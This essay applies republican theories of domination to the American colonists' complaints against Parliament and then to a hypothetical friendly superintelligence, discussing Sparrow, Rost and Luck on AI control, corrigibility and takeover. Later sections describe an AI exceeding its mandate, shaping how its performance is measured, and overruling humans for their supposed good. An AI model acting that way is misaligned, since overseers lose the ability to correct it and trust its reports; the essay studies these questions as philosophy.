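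Since only laws can reliably restrain the strong, Pettit wants a state to enforce them, but the state then has more power over people than any of them has. His solution is that citizens must share control of it. He names three powers that they must take away:

- the power to keep people in the country against their will
- the power to single out some of them for worse treatment
- the power to choose whatever laws it likes, even if they apply to everybody.

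A right to leave deals with the first power, and the rule of law, with independent courts, deals with the second. Dealing with the third requires elections and the right to challenge the government in court, in the press and in the street. Colonists were free to leave, though this was hard for a farmer with a family. But Parliament imposed taxes on them that it did not impose in Britain, and they had no part in choosing it. They could challenge it through pamphlets and riots, which sometimes worked.

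People who control the state together will still lose some decisions, and Pettit proposes a test for whether they are nonetheless free. If the state decides to build a prison near someone's house, he should have good reason to think it was just tough luck, because the system would have made the same decision even if nobody in authority had been hostile or indifferent to him. A distiller in Rhode Island had no such reason in 1764. The members of Parliament who taxed his molasses did not answer to him, and their own voters' support depended on making people elsewhere pay.

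Pettit once defined arbitrary power as power whose holder is not forced to track the interests of the people it affects. Skinner objects that the early writers never drew that contrast, and it matters a great deal when the ruler is mild. If Parliament had been forced to serve American interests, for example by an unbreakable rule that its members must pay every tax they laid on America, its power might no longer have been arbitrary by Pettit's old definition, even though Americans still had no say. Dulany might have been content with that, since his main complaint was that Parliament could tax America without hurting anyone at home. Hopkins would have said that the master had merely become more dependable. Pettit now sides with Hopkins, since he requires citizens to control the state themselves.

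### Whose will governs Price's free state

Price is harder to place. In his revised definition, he condemns a power over which people "have no controul". Pettit could accept that definition almost as it stands, but Price arrived at it from the idea of self-government. Elazar (2020), in *The Downfall of All Slavish Hierarchies*, describes civil liberty in Price as the power of individuals and communities to govern themselves. This liberty needs three kinds of institution: laws that let people follow their own judgement in civil and religious matters, representation that gives every free agent a part in government, and confederations that protect each community from the others. An outside ruler who left everyone alone would provide the laws but not the representation or the confederations.

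Price's opponents also seem to have thought he was writing about self-government. According to the Jack Miller Center's summary, another article by Elazar argues that Bentham meant his definitions of liberty to make self-government look absurd as an ideal.

Price's moral philosophy suggests why self-government mattered so much to him. Molivas (1997), in *Richard Price, the Debate on Free Will, and Natural Rights*, finds the same idea in Price's ethics, where a rational being is a law unto himself, and in his politics, where such a being ought to be his own legislator. *Richard Price and Edmund Burke* (2009) goes further and bases Price's case for democracy on his belief that each person has a moral duty to help ensure the good government of his community. If that is right, even a mild ruler wrongs his subjects by taking over a duty that belongs to them. He may govern better than they would,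 but he cannot fulfil their moral duties for them.

Elazar points out that Price also thought people without liberty lost the chance to keep improving towards the perfection of God. Price supposed that thousands of people with Newton's gifts had lived and died in ignorance. His argument resembles Priestley's about schooling and has the same limit, because a ruler who taught everyone well and let them think as they pleased might produce more Newtons than a badly governed republic.

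It is hard to call any of this self-rule, because citizens will always disagree about what the state should command. For that reason, Pettit dismisses the idea that each citizen could turn the state's commands into commands he gives himself. Price's phrase about every man being his own legislator relies on something very like that idea. So does the view that a free state is one ruled by the will of its majority, if majority rule is supposed to make the outvoted free as well.

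If Otis had got the American members of Parliament he wanted, they could still have lost every important vote, because Britons outnumbered the colonists by more than two to one. By Price's definition, nobody would have been enslaved if Britain and America made up one community, since its majority would have been ruling. But if America was a separate community, it would still have been enslaved, because a will distinct from its own majority's would have governed it. Price, like nearly everyone on his side, assumed that America was separate, but his definition gives no way to tell. Pettit can ask the more useful question of whether Americans who lost a vote had good reason to put it down to luck. They might have, if British and American members had divided differently on different questions, but not if the British members had voted together every year to shift their own taxes onto the colonists.

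But the people who control a state might themselves dominate a minority. Thomas Simpson and the philosopher Niko Kolodny both argue that if the people are strong enough to check the state, they must be strong enough to crush any one citizen. Pettit answers that a people is more like a team that can carry out a few plans laid down in advance, such as voting in an election or challenging a law, than an agent that can make up new ones. Drivers who follow the rules of the road jointly prevent collisions, he says, but this gives them no way to attack cyclists together.

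This is a good answer to the fear of a mob with a single will. It answers Hopkins's fear less well, because the British voters he described needed no new plan and only had to vote, as usual, for the candidate who promised to tax somebody else. Pettit would say that rules against singling people out should stop this. But then those rules protect the minority more than its votes do, and they don't always stop a law that burdens a group without naming it. A law requiring every minister to accept the Church of England's articles would apply to all ministers alike, but only Dissenters would mind. Price's rule that nobody should interfere with a man who is not harming others would protect the Dissenters better, but it is a rule about what governments may do to individuals, so a mild despot could keep it.

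### Standing beneath another person

Kolodny thinks that writers like Pettit have noticed a real wrong but misdescribed it. Summarizing his book *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny (2024) says that people have a distinctive objection to being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. He took inspiration from the republican revival, but he thinks people hate having a master because it makes them inferiors.

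Kolodny's argument begins with a state that governs as well as possible. As Wilson (2024) explains in a review, also titled *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny sets aside two ordinary kinds of complaint: that somebody could have made our lives better and did not, and that somebody has invaded our bodies or property. An ideal state could meet every claim of the first kind and use force only to defend people's rights, yet most of us would still think it had to justify its position over us. Kolodny concludes that the remaining complaint must be about inferiority. The colonists' case is almost the same, except that they also objected to bad taxes.

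Inequalities of power are everywhere, and Kolodny objects only to those that nothing tempers. A ship's captain has power over a passenger, but the voyage ends, the captain's orders concern only the ship, and the two may be equals on shore. A state's power covers nearly everything and lasts for life, so tempering it takes further conditions. For example, officials must use no more discretion than their jobs require, and people must have an equal opportunity to influence what those in power decide.

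Pettit stresses that on this theory a difference in power makes someone an inferior only if it registers with the people concerned. This can happen because the stronger party uses the power or endorses having it, or because the weaker party submits to it. Submission includes feeling grateful when the stronger party holds back.

On this reading, the Declaratory Act of March 1766 could anger colonists even though it took no money from them, because in it Parliament plainly affirmed its own superiority. The colonists' joy at the repeal of the Stamp Act that month also looks like part of the problem, because rejoicing at a superior's kindness is one way of accepting that he is a superior. Price may have felt something similar when he refused to discuss taxes as repayment for British favours. His remark about the humiliation of having a master no better than oneself is also a complaint about rank.

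Pettit argues that this account gives the law a much smaller role than his own does. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If her only problem were inferiority, he could solve it without any change in the law, by being entirely well disposed and taking no pleasure in his power. Nora could also solve it by refusing to submit, so Pettit points out that she would be partly to blame if she didn't. This is uncomfortably close to the belief of many Americans that people who remained in slavery had chosen it. Kolodny could fairly reply that few people can safely stay defiant for long. But he would still have to say whether a colony would have anything left to complain of if Parliament were kind and slightly uneasy about its power. Hopkins thought it would.

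The two theories also differ over collective rulers. A collective can dominate people, but Kolodny thinks it cannot be their superior, because only individuals can rank above or below one another, a point Pettit accepts. An American therefore could not complain that Parliament as a body was his superior, only that its members were, or perhaps the Englishmen who elected them. Kolodny allows for this, since he says that a state, without its robes and badges, is other people. But the complaint then depends on there being people behind the ruler. It seems to fit Parliament well enough, since Americans could name its members and considered them their equals.

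Kolodny objects that, on Pettit's theory, nobody can ever escape domination, because a few people could always gang up on any one of us. Pettit replies that a group that might form is not yet an agent with power over us. He imagines someone entering a café full of hostile racists. They dominate the newcomer if each knows that the rest would back him up in telling the newcomer to get out, but not if each is hostile without knowing that the others are. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, suggests instead that domination is part of a social structure, so that a bare ability to interfere would not count. A Parliament that could pass laws and enforce them with a navy would count as dominating the colonists on any of these views.

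Equal influence is a weaker requirement than it first seems. According to Pettit, a formal procedure passes Kolodny's test if each vote would have the same chance of deciding the outcome when every pattern of other votes is equally likely. A procedure can pass even if a permanent minority loses every vote, so a Parliament with Otis's American members might have passed. Kolodny also leaves open whether a state that meets his other conditions needs equal influence at all. Wilson sees the same possibility, since equal consideration from the state might be enough to temper its power. Someone who thinks inferiority is the basic wrong can therefore be more forgiving of a mild ruler than Hopkins was.

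### Colonies under good government

Philosophers have asked the same question about modern empires. Lea Ypi's *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) argues that taking over and ruling another people is wrong in itself, apart from the massacres and theft that usually go with it. Valentini's *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* illustrates this view with two examples, then argues against it.

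In one hypothetical case, Sweden takes over Canada peacefully but without asking. It governs justly, and Canadians keep their civil liberties, their social services and an equal part in decisions. In another, a slave has freely agreed to belong to a wholly benevolent master and is no worse off for it. Ypi would find a wrong in how Sweden acquired its power and in how the master's power is structured. In her view, both relationships lack the equality and reciprocity that people owe one another when they make decisions together.

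The pamphleteers' complaint was mostly about structure. Britain had not conquered an existing country of colonists, since their ancestors had gone to America as British subjects. The nations whose land they occupied had far more reason to complain of a takeover. Price would have agreed about the slave, because he held that a people could not give an outsider the right to rule them, even by agreement. He might have been less worried about Canada than Ypi is, because Canadians outnumber Swedes by about four to one and with equal votes could soon have governed Sweden.

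Valentini asks whom such a takeover wrongs. If it wrongs individuals because they never consented, the same principle would condemn ordinary policing and government. A policeman may stop an attacker who has not consented to his authority, and may keep doing so even if the attacker would only ever agree to laws that let him steal and speed. Most people in Spain and the Netherlands never consented to their governments either, and nobody calls them colonised. Johnson had made much the same point against the colonists.

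Ypi might say that citizens of those countries, unlike colonial subjects, have an equal capacity to change the law. Valentini replies that they don't, since an American president can do far more to change the law than a voter. And if equal legal rights are enough, the Canadians in her example had them.

The other possibility is that the takeover wrongs the Canadian people as a single agent with a will of its own. Valentini rejects this because she thinks only individuals matter morally in the end. She concludes that there may be no distinctive wrong of this kind, and that if there is, actual colonies almost never involved it. She still thinks colonialism was wrong for countless other reasons.

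Her objection also applies to Price whenever he speaks of a community as if it were one person who could be free or enslaved. *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* may offer a way between her two options. It argues that a colonial power stands in an unequal and non-reciprocal relation to the many people it rules, taken together. This seems right for Parliament, and it does not imply that the policeman does wrong. He is bound by the law he enforces, and the attacker has the same say in making it as everyone else, whereas the colonists were bound by laws that did not bind the people who made them.

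### The distant king

For a long time most colonists did not object to George III, so their attitude to him is a useful test of all these theories. Price would call an empire free if each state made its own internal laws and set its own taxes, even if one monarch held the supreme executive power over all of them. Hamilton said in 1775 that Americans owed their dependence to the king alone. The historian Eric Nelson argues in *The Royalist Revolution* (2014) that patriots wanted the king to have more power so that he could protect them from Parliament. If he is right, people who refused to live at Parliament's will were asking to rely more on one man whom they had not elected and could not remove.

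By Skinner's standard, the answer depends on what the king could do at his own discretion. He would have little arbitrary power if he only carried out each assembly's laws and could raise no money without its agreement. If he could block those laws whenever he liked, he would have a good deal, and his subjects would be dependent on him even if he never did it. Nelson's patriots might answer that they wanted the king to use his power against Parliament, not against them. But they would then have been safe from Parliament only as long as he chose to protect them, and Sidney would have recognised this as dependence on another man's will.

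Pettit would look for ways Americans could control the king. An assembly that paid the governor's salary had some power over the king's servants, which is why Dickinson cared so much about who controlled the money. If the assemblies kept control of taxes and the courts stayed independent, they might check the king's power tolerably well. Without those checks, he would dominate the colonists as surely as Parliament did and, as one man, could change his mind faster.

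Price could accept the king as a magistrate to whom free peoples had entrusted a job, but his view runs into difficulty because several peoples would share the same magistrate. If Massachusetts wanted to dismiss him and Britain wanted to keep him, one of them would have to live under an executive that most of its people had rejected. Price had described a senate that could settle disputes between the states of Europe, and an empire with a single king seems to need such a senate even more.

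Kolodny's theory may explain better than the others why Americans preferred the king to Parliament. This is surprising, because a hereditary king stands above other people more obviously than anyone else does, and hardly anything tempers his position. But he stood above the people of London and Boston alike, so loyalty to him did not put a Bostonian beneath a Londoner. Parliament's power did, because some Londoners helped to choose it and no Bostonian could. Kolodny recognises a complaint about standing below favoured fellow citizens, and he could say that the colonists felt this one keenly while they were still used to kings, though he would still have to count the king as their superior.

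A theory like Ypi's, which requires equal and reciprocal terms, gives a similar result. The peoples of such an empire would be on equal terms with one another but not with the king. Valentini would ask how he treated particular people, and their lack of consent would not settle the matter.

The colonists probably had more than one complaint. Dependence best explains why Hopkins and Dickinson did not care whether Parliament was kind, and inferior status best explains why so many of their readers would accept the power of a king but not of fellow subjects. Price's empire was never tried, because Congress renounced the king in July 1776.

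### When a mild ruler wrongs its subjects

Suppose that a ruler's laws are good, its subjects are content, and it has no plans to treat them worse. It still wrongs them under the following conditions:

- For Skinner, it is enough that the ruler holds arbitrary power over them, whether or not they notice. They are free only if they live under laws that they or their elected representatives make.
- For Pettit, the ruler must be able to interfere more or less at will in their basic liberties, without their sharing control of it on terms equal enough for the losers to blame bad luck.
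- For Price, the ruler's will must be distinct from that of the community's majority, and the community must have no control over it. An ancestor's agreement is no excuse.
- For Kolodny, some particular person must stand above them, in a way that registers with the people concerned and that nothing sufficiently tempers. A ruler that is not a person cannot itself be their superior, though there may be people behind it who are.
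- For Ypi, the ruler must either have taken power without their consent or deny them an equal part in decisions.
- For Valentini, the lack of consent is not enough, and the subjects must point to some injustice that the ruler does to individuals.

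## Whether a friendly superintelligence would be another distant Parliament

Pettit's examples of people with dominating power are employers, husbands and governments, but his definition doesn't require the master to be human. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, told *Life* magazine that once computers got control, people "would survive at their sufferance", and with luck might become their pets. Many researchers who worry about this have tried to work out how to build a friendly AI, a superintelligence well disposed to human beings that takes account of their interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even if they succeeded, people would be slaves.

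His argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices whenever it liked.
2. People could not resist or remove it, because it could use its greater intelligence to defeat anything they tried.
3. Anyone who holds such a power over others dominates them, even if he never uses it.
4. So a superintelligence would dominate people, and they would be unfree, however friendly it was.

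This is the colonists' argument with a machine in Parliament's place. Sparrow himself compares our position to that of pets. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but the dog can run and play only as long as the owner allows it.

The comparison with pets, unlike the one with slaves, invites an objection. A dog can't manage a house, so it may lose very little by having an owner, and perhaps people would be just as helpless beside a superintelligence. When defenders of Parliament appealed to "the superiority of the British state", Price mostly denied that Britain was superior. He argued that its wealth had corrupted it, that the colonies would soon have as many people, and that Americans were probably as well informed and more virtuous. He could not have said this about a superintelligence. But he also wrote that parents lose their authority once their children can acquire property and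 judge for themselves. That standard is fixed, so adults who meet it would still meet it after somebody much cleverer arrived.

Sparrow's argument depends mostly on the second step, which he doesn't defend. He calls it "an article of faith" among people who write about superintelligence, and says he struggles to form an opinion on whether such machines are coming at all. Greater intelligence doesn't always bring power, since a brilliant prisoner may stay in his cell for life. If people could keep a superintelligence confined, Sparrow's argument would not apply to it. But the researchers he is arguing with can't easily raise this objection. They worry about the machine's motives precisely because they think nobody could control it.

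### An AI that consults and an AI that obeys

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI could leave people unfree even if it interfered only when this served their interests, because a dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good is still a dictator. He thinks power that serves our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it.

He then considers two more promising proposals. In the first, the AI asks people what they want and listens to their deliberations before it acts. In the second, people make the decisions and the AI only carries them out, as an executive carries out the laws of a legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in the second proposal, because people can certainly use an AI as a tool for their own ends. But he objects to both on the grounds that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". The government must justify itself in terms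 that citizens accept, and if they reject its reasons, they must be able to stop it, ultimately by overthrowing it. A superintelligence might justify itself perfectly, but nobody could stop it if they rejected its reasons.

Hopkins had asked for something like the first proposal when he wanted Parliament to give the colonies notice of new measures and hear their agents. Parliament could have heard the agents at length and still passed the Stamp Act. An AI that consulted everyone would listen far better than Parliament, but people would still depend on its willingness to act on what they said.

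The second proposal is closer to what Price wanted, since he thought of a king as a state employee, like the men who mend its roads. But a state can dismiss a road-mender or stop his wages, whereas an AI that carries out people's decisions because it chooses to obeys them only for as long as it likes. It would also have to choose how to carry those decisions out. If a legislature told it to halve road deaths, it might rebuild junctions, lower speed limits or keep everyone at home after dark, and choosing between these is a large part of governing.

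Some researchers hope for a guarantee that a friendly AI would never turn against people. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits, but he still thinks people would be subject to the machine's whims as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, they would be free only if the machine were unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a machine with them would count as an agent. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake it had made about what people's interests are.

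Sparrow also uses Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He notes that a superintelligence would probably have no eyes, and that looking into its security cameras would reassure nobody. He expects people to pander to it as cats and dogs do to us, and to struggle to make plans while wondering how it will react. This seems likely if people think it might change its mind, but if they trusted it completely, they might not pander at all. The test therefore works better for a master who is only fairly reliable than for the one Sparrow is worried about.

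### Price's reasons from distance

Sparrow does not mention the colonists, so the comparison here is this report's own. Price listed reasons why a distant state makes a worse master than a despot at home. Some, but not all, of these reasons apply to a friendly superintelligence.

| Price's reason | Parliament and America | A friendly superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler and subjects have no fellow-feeling | Most members had never met the people they taxed | Lapses if its goodwill is real |
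| The ruler does not see the suffering it causes | News took weeks to cross the Atlantic | Lapses, since it could watch closely |
| It cannot judge what its subjects can bear | Ministers relied on poor information | Largely lapses |
| It gains by shifting burdens onto them | American revenue would spare British taxpayers | Lapses if the machine serves no one else |
| Nobody feels disgrace when many share it | Members and voters could all blame one another | Unclear: one machine can't share the blame, but it may feel no shame |
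| It relies on greedy servants | Governors and customs officers ran the colonies | Lapses if machines do their work |
| Subjects can hardly shake it off | They would have to fight a war | Applies more strongly |
| Only its own discretion limits it | It claimed power "in all cases whatsoever" | Applies more strongly |
| It needs an army to be obeyed | It sent troops to Boston | Probably lapses, which is bad news for the subjects |

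The first entry slightly overstates the case for the machine. A ruler who lives among his subjects may come to like them, but he also has to live under his own laws. A friendly AI could like people without having to live under the laws it made for them. It would never breathe bad air or wait for a hospital bed, so people would have to rely on its goodwill alone, without the protection that Dulany thought shared burdens gave non-voters in Britain.

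The machine's knowledge would also be a mixed benefit. Otis would have been delighted with a ruler that didn't rely on vagabonds for its American news. But merchants had smuggled molasses for decades because London wasn't watching closely. Much of the colonists' freedom under a Parliament they did not elect came from its ignorance of what they were doing. Under a ruler that noticed all the smuggling, they would have had only as much freedom as it chose to allow.

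A superintelligence would also be harder to escape than Parliament. Price expected the colonies to outgrow Britain, so if they couldn't win in 1776, their grandchildren probably could. People who write about superintelligence often expect the machine to grow more powerful relative to people, because a machine that can design a slightly better machine may set off a long series of improvements. People would then have their best chance to resist at the start, when they had the least reason to.

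Price said that Britain could never let the colonies judge how far its authority reached, because this "would be to destroy it entirely". In practice the colonists did judge, through boycotts, riots and juries that would not convict. Parliament needed the cooperation of thousands of people, including its own soldiers, whom British taxpayers had to pay. A superintelligence that could replace clerks, police and soldiers with machines would need nobody's cooperation, so people could not resist it by withholding theirs.

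Hopkins's point that a nation outlives any good master might also not apply, since a machine need not die or face an election. People could rely on a machine's good aims for much longer than on those of any good king, but there would also be no heir to correct aims that were slightly wrong.

Nearly all the reasons that no longer apply when the superintelligence is friendly are predictions about how badly a distant master will behave. The reasons that grow stronger concern what the subjects could do about it. Hopkins's forecast about elections therefore has little force here, but his sentence about the good master still applies in full.

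Nobody in America made Parliament, but people would have to build a superintelligence, and they might do so knowing that it would rule them. Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. By Price's rule, such an agreement would bind at most the people who made it. Their children would have the right to take back their liberty, but that right would be of little use against a ruler that nobody could remove.

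### When the ruler is much cleverer than the ruled

Members of Parliament were no cleverer than the people they taxed. Dickinson could work out from the customs accounts that the Townshend duties made little sense as a way to raise money. Rost (2026), in the preprint *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume cognitive comparability, meaning that the minds of rulers and ruled work in roughly the same way and at roughly the same level. Pettit's theory, for instance, requires that citizens be able to tell when their government is interfering with them arbitrarily.

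To find out what depends on this assumption, Rost sets six requirements for any plan to give an artificial system a part in government. A plan must meet all six, though Rost admits that existing institutions don't fully do so. Rost applies each requirement first to an institution whose experts know more, but not vastly more, than the people who oversee them, and then to a superintelligence.

| Requirement | What it asks | Existing example | Result for a superintelligence |
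|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can it justify its power in terms citizens can assess? | A scoring program in American sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, question it and punish it? | Central banks | Fails, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
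| Non-domination | Can people contest and direct what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' power to object to EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

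The superintelligence in this test has a limited job, such as checking that states keep a treaty, and elected governments control everything else. They can suspend or dissolve its role, and it needs them to renew its mandate from time to time. Rost assumes that it tries to do its job. Hopkins and Dickinson wanted much the same from Parliament when they accepted its power over trade and denied it any other, but they had no means of dissolving it.

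Rost thinks such limits would weaken in three ways. Legislatures would see how well the machine did its job and vote to give it more work. In a crisis it would exceed its mandate, and people would approve afterwards because it had succeeded. And since no clear line separates one problem from another, it could always find a reason to deal with the next one. The Spanish kings Dickinson described had gained power in the second way, but he saw such growth as a trick of bad rulers. Rost's first way involves no trick, and each extension may be a sensible decision.

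The two failures that Rost says need new theory both come from the gap in intelligence. On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes a ruler whose reasons people cannot see from one whose reasons they could not follow even if they saw them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges use a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, provided the judges received warnings about it. The program's workings were hidden only because its maker claimed them as a trade secret. Disclosure would have solved that problem, but it would not help people follow a superintelligence's reasoning if that reasoning were beyond any human mind.

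Rost argues that republicans normally deal with a dominating institution by reforming it, such as by tightening its mandate or replacing its officials. If a superintelligence's power comes from the gap in ability between it and humans, there is no particular rule or official to change.

Corrigibility, or acceptance of correction, bears on Sparrow's obedient executive. Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. But he lived among people who expected him to resign and could have made his life unpleasant if he hadn't. A superintelligence might accept correction because it was willing to, because its design prevented it from resisting, or because it was too weak to refuse. Rost points out that the first assumes people have already given it the right aims, nobody has shown how to achieve the second, and the third means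 it is hardly a superintelligence. Rost leaves open whether a machine might reason its own way to accepting correction because it saw the value of people's trust. Sparrow would count even that as obedience that lasts only as long as the machine chooses.

Rost finds that the checks would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators with economists on their staff can still question its governors, see whether it has met its inflation target and appoint someone else. But all these checks depend on somebody being able to tell whether the bank is doing well, and if nobody can, they all fail. Results alone might not help, since a much cleverer ruler could foresee how people would measure its performance and shape the measurements.

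The colonists' experience suggests that this argument is incomplete. They could boycott British goods or turn back a ship without understanding Parliament's reasoning. People who could not follow a superintelligence's reasons might still keep it in check if it needed something from them, as Parliament needed buyers for British goods. Their power would come from that need, though understanding would help them use it well. Rost's argument is strongest when combined with Sparrow's second step, the claim that people would have lost this power too.

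Rost considers the objection that the result is rigged, because the requirements come largely from democratic and republican theory and the ruler is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost first replies that the same requirements give mixed results for existing institutions. That shows the requirements can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence ever had a chance of passing. Rost also replies, more convincingly, that even if the failure was certain from the start, it is useful to learn which requirements rest on an assumption nobody had needed to state.

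Rost also tested only a single machine, and suggests that several machines with different aims might check one another. The patriots who wanted a stronger king to protect them from Parliament had a similar idea. Such an arrangement might well make life safer, but people would then depend on the machines continuing to disagree.

### Who the master would be

A company or a state might direct the machine, which would then be less like Parliament than like a customs officer who is always on duty. In *Digital Domination*, Matthew Hamilton (2025) finds this kind of power already at work in social media and advertising, though he isn't writing about superintelligence. The algorithms that choose what people see can influence their opinions and elections, and users have little control over the executives in charge of those algorithms. He gives the example of Myanmar, where the army used Facebook to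 stir up hatred and genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The company's executives decided whether that material stayed up, and the victims had no authority over them.

Matthew Hamilton argues that a national government can't properly control a multinational company, and that Americans would have had no way to hold TikTok's Chinese owner to account if somebody had used the app's algorithm against them. Price would have recognised this problem of distance. Hamilton wants institutions above the state to control such companies, much as Price wanted a senate for Europe.

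Unlike the colonists under Parliament, users can leave by deleting their accounts. Matthew Hamilton answers that avoiding all such systems would mean giving up most of the internet, often including the parts people need for work. He adds that someone who does give it up must still live under politicians whom users elected. The second answer is better because it applies however much a person is willing to give up.

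Some of Matthew Hamilton's examples of domination are much too slight. In one, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements won't spoil the surprise, and Hamilton says the man experiences domination. A spoiled surprise hardly affects what Pettit calls the basic liberties.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Matthew Hamilton discusses, think that rule by algorithm might reduce domination. They argue that an algorithm cannot dominate anyone because it has no will, and that it applies a rule without an official's moods and prejudices. But they concede that an algorithm may pass on the will of its makers. If a bank lets a program decide who gets a loan, borrowers need some control over the bank.

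Price had said much the same in *Additional Observations on the Nature and Value of Civil Liberty* about representatives who become the "instruments" of a higher will. So if a company could reliably direct a superintelligence, the company would be the master. Several reasons in the table that had stopped applying would then apply again. A company has to please its investors and a government its voters, and either could shift its burdens onto people who are neither. They could also share the blame among themselves. The superintelligence would still have its advantages over Parliament's officers, because it would know more and would never refuse an order.

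Such a master might be easier to check than a machine with aims of its own, since companies must obey courts and some governments face elections. But this protects the people who live where the company does. If an American company's machine governed people in Kenya, American voters might be able to restrain it but Kenyans could not, and the Kenyans would be in what Price called external slavery. He noticed that even "the meanest person among us" thought he had subjects in America. Kolodny's complaint about inferiority would apply too, because particular people behind the machine would stand above the people it governed.

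Sparrow suspects that researchers worry about friendliness rather than power partly because most people think of liberty as the absence of restraint, and partly because technology fortunes pay for much of the research. He names the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received money from the investor Peter Thiel, and the Future of Life Institute, which received money from Elon Musk. These influences may explain what some researchers chose to study, but they can't show that the researchers were wrong. The explanation also fits the Future of Life Institute rather badly. According to Rost, over 133,000 people have signed its statement calling for international action to prevent the uncontrolled development of superintelligence, which is not far from what Sparrow wanted.

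A machine that rules people and that nobody can remove remains hypothetical, because developers can still withhold their systems. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the model's release in September 2026 after safety tests.

If a friendly superintelligence existed and nobody directed it, its likeness to Parliament would depend on whether it had a will. Sparrow assumes it would, since he discusses what it might want. But it could also be a system that kept applying its makers' rules after they had died or lost the ability to change them. On Sparks and Jayaram's view, there would then be no master. Price defines slavery in one passage as subjection to a *will* other than the community's own, and in another as subjection to a *power* the people cannot control. Parliament fit both definitions, so he never had to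 choose between them. People living under laws that no one could repeal would be subject to no master's will but still unable to govern themselves, and Price would probably have called that slavery too.

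## Whether perfect wisdom and goodness would answer the complaint

Price made one exception to his rule that people who live under a power they cannot control are slaves. In the second section of *Additional Observations on the Nature and Value of Civil Liberty*, he wrote that God's government is perfect because it cannot oppress anyone, and that "Subjection to it is the same with complete freedom". He then imagined men whose wisdom and goodness were completely dependable. Such men "could not possess too much power", he said, and the love of liberty itself would make people hurry to submit to their direction.

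This exception is odd in a tract that also says a master's servants are not free, however kindly he treats them. Price thought it harmless because no such men exist. He believed that nothing intoxicates the mind as much as power, and that men who get it have almost always used it for "grinding their fellow-men". He supposed that the first absolute governments began when a people had benefited from some man's wisdom or courage and trusted him with unlimited power, which they soon regretted.

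### Wisdom and the right to rule

Later in the same section, Price argued that being cleverer or better than other people gives nobody a right to rule them. On this view, a king isn't good enough to be trusted with absolute power, and even if he were, his goodness would not entitle him to it. Since both arguments count against every human ruler, Price never had to ask whether they were consistent with each other.

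The two arguments lead to different conclusions about a ruler that is better than any human being. If a superintelligence could not go wrong, the first argument implies that people would be completely free under its rule and ought to want it. The second implies that the superintelligence would have no more right to govern them than a stranger has.

Price could have pointed out that in his example the people go to the perfect men, who don't impose themselves. The best surgeon in a town still has no right to operate on people who haven't asked him to. Perhaps a perfect ruler would also have to wait for an invitation. But Price held that no generation can give away the liberty of the next, so the ruler would have to ask each generation again and leave if it refused. A ruler that good might well do this, but people's right to refuse would last only as long as the ruler respected it.

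Price also assumed that God had marked out man, "by his figure and superior powers", to govern the animals. A superintelligence might claim to be marked out in the same way to govern people, but people, unlike cattle, would still meet Price's standard for governing themselves.

Price's comparison between free peoples and honest men left open whether a mild despot's subjects are unfree because the mildness may stop or because it comes from someone else's will. His exception for God favours the first answer. God's will is someone else's too, yet Price called subjection to it freedom because oppression under it is impossible. Hopkins's sentence about the good master contains no such exception, though he was thinking only of human masters.

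Price's idea of moral liberty suggests another explanation. He believed that a man not ruled by his passions would always want to do right, so God commands only what such a man would choose anyway. Admirers of a superintelligence could say the same about its commands, and so excuse it for overruling people in the name of their own freedom.

### Luck's comparison with God

Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, also compares a perfect ruler with God. In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Luck replies to Sparrow's argument that a friendly superintelligence would be our master because we could not resist it. Luck rewrites the argument like this:

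1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. God would dominate us.
4. So we should not want God to exist.

Luck addresses the argument to anyone who would *like* there to be a God, believers or not, so it doesn't assume that God exists. The God they would like needs only as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly machine, and might never interfere in the world.

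Luck then goes through Sparrow's reasons and finds that they apply equally well to God. God might ask people's opinion before sending a flood, but they could not remove him if he ignored it. Nor can anyone look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning but would still be glad if God existed must have made a mistake somewhere.

Sparrow could accept the conclusion and say that he would rather no such being existed. He could also point to a difference between hoping for a God and building a machine. Luck's God is good by definition, so a cruel being would not be the one people had hoped for. But people who build a machine hoping it will be perfectly good have to live with whatever they have built.

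Luck also quotes a passing remark from Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). After listing what a state must do to prevent domination, Pettit worried that the list might be unattainable, and that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could keep such a republic going. Luck concedes that this may be rhetoric, but suggests that Pettit's intuition may conflict with Sparrow's. The remark seems too slight to support that suggestion. Pettit was asking whether people are good enough to run a republic. Incorruptible officials would help with that, but citizens could still dismiss them.

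### Two imagined futures

Luck's positive case rests on two stories. In both, a friendly superintelligence gives humanity technologies that, despite its efforts, make people decadent. Fearing that other civilisations will threaten their luxury, people decide to strike first at any that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In the first story, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against human interests when that is right, and it stops the attack.

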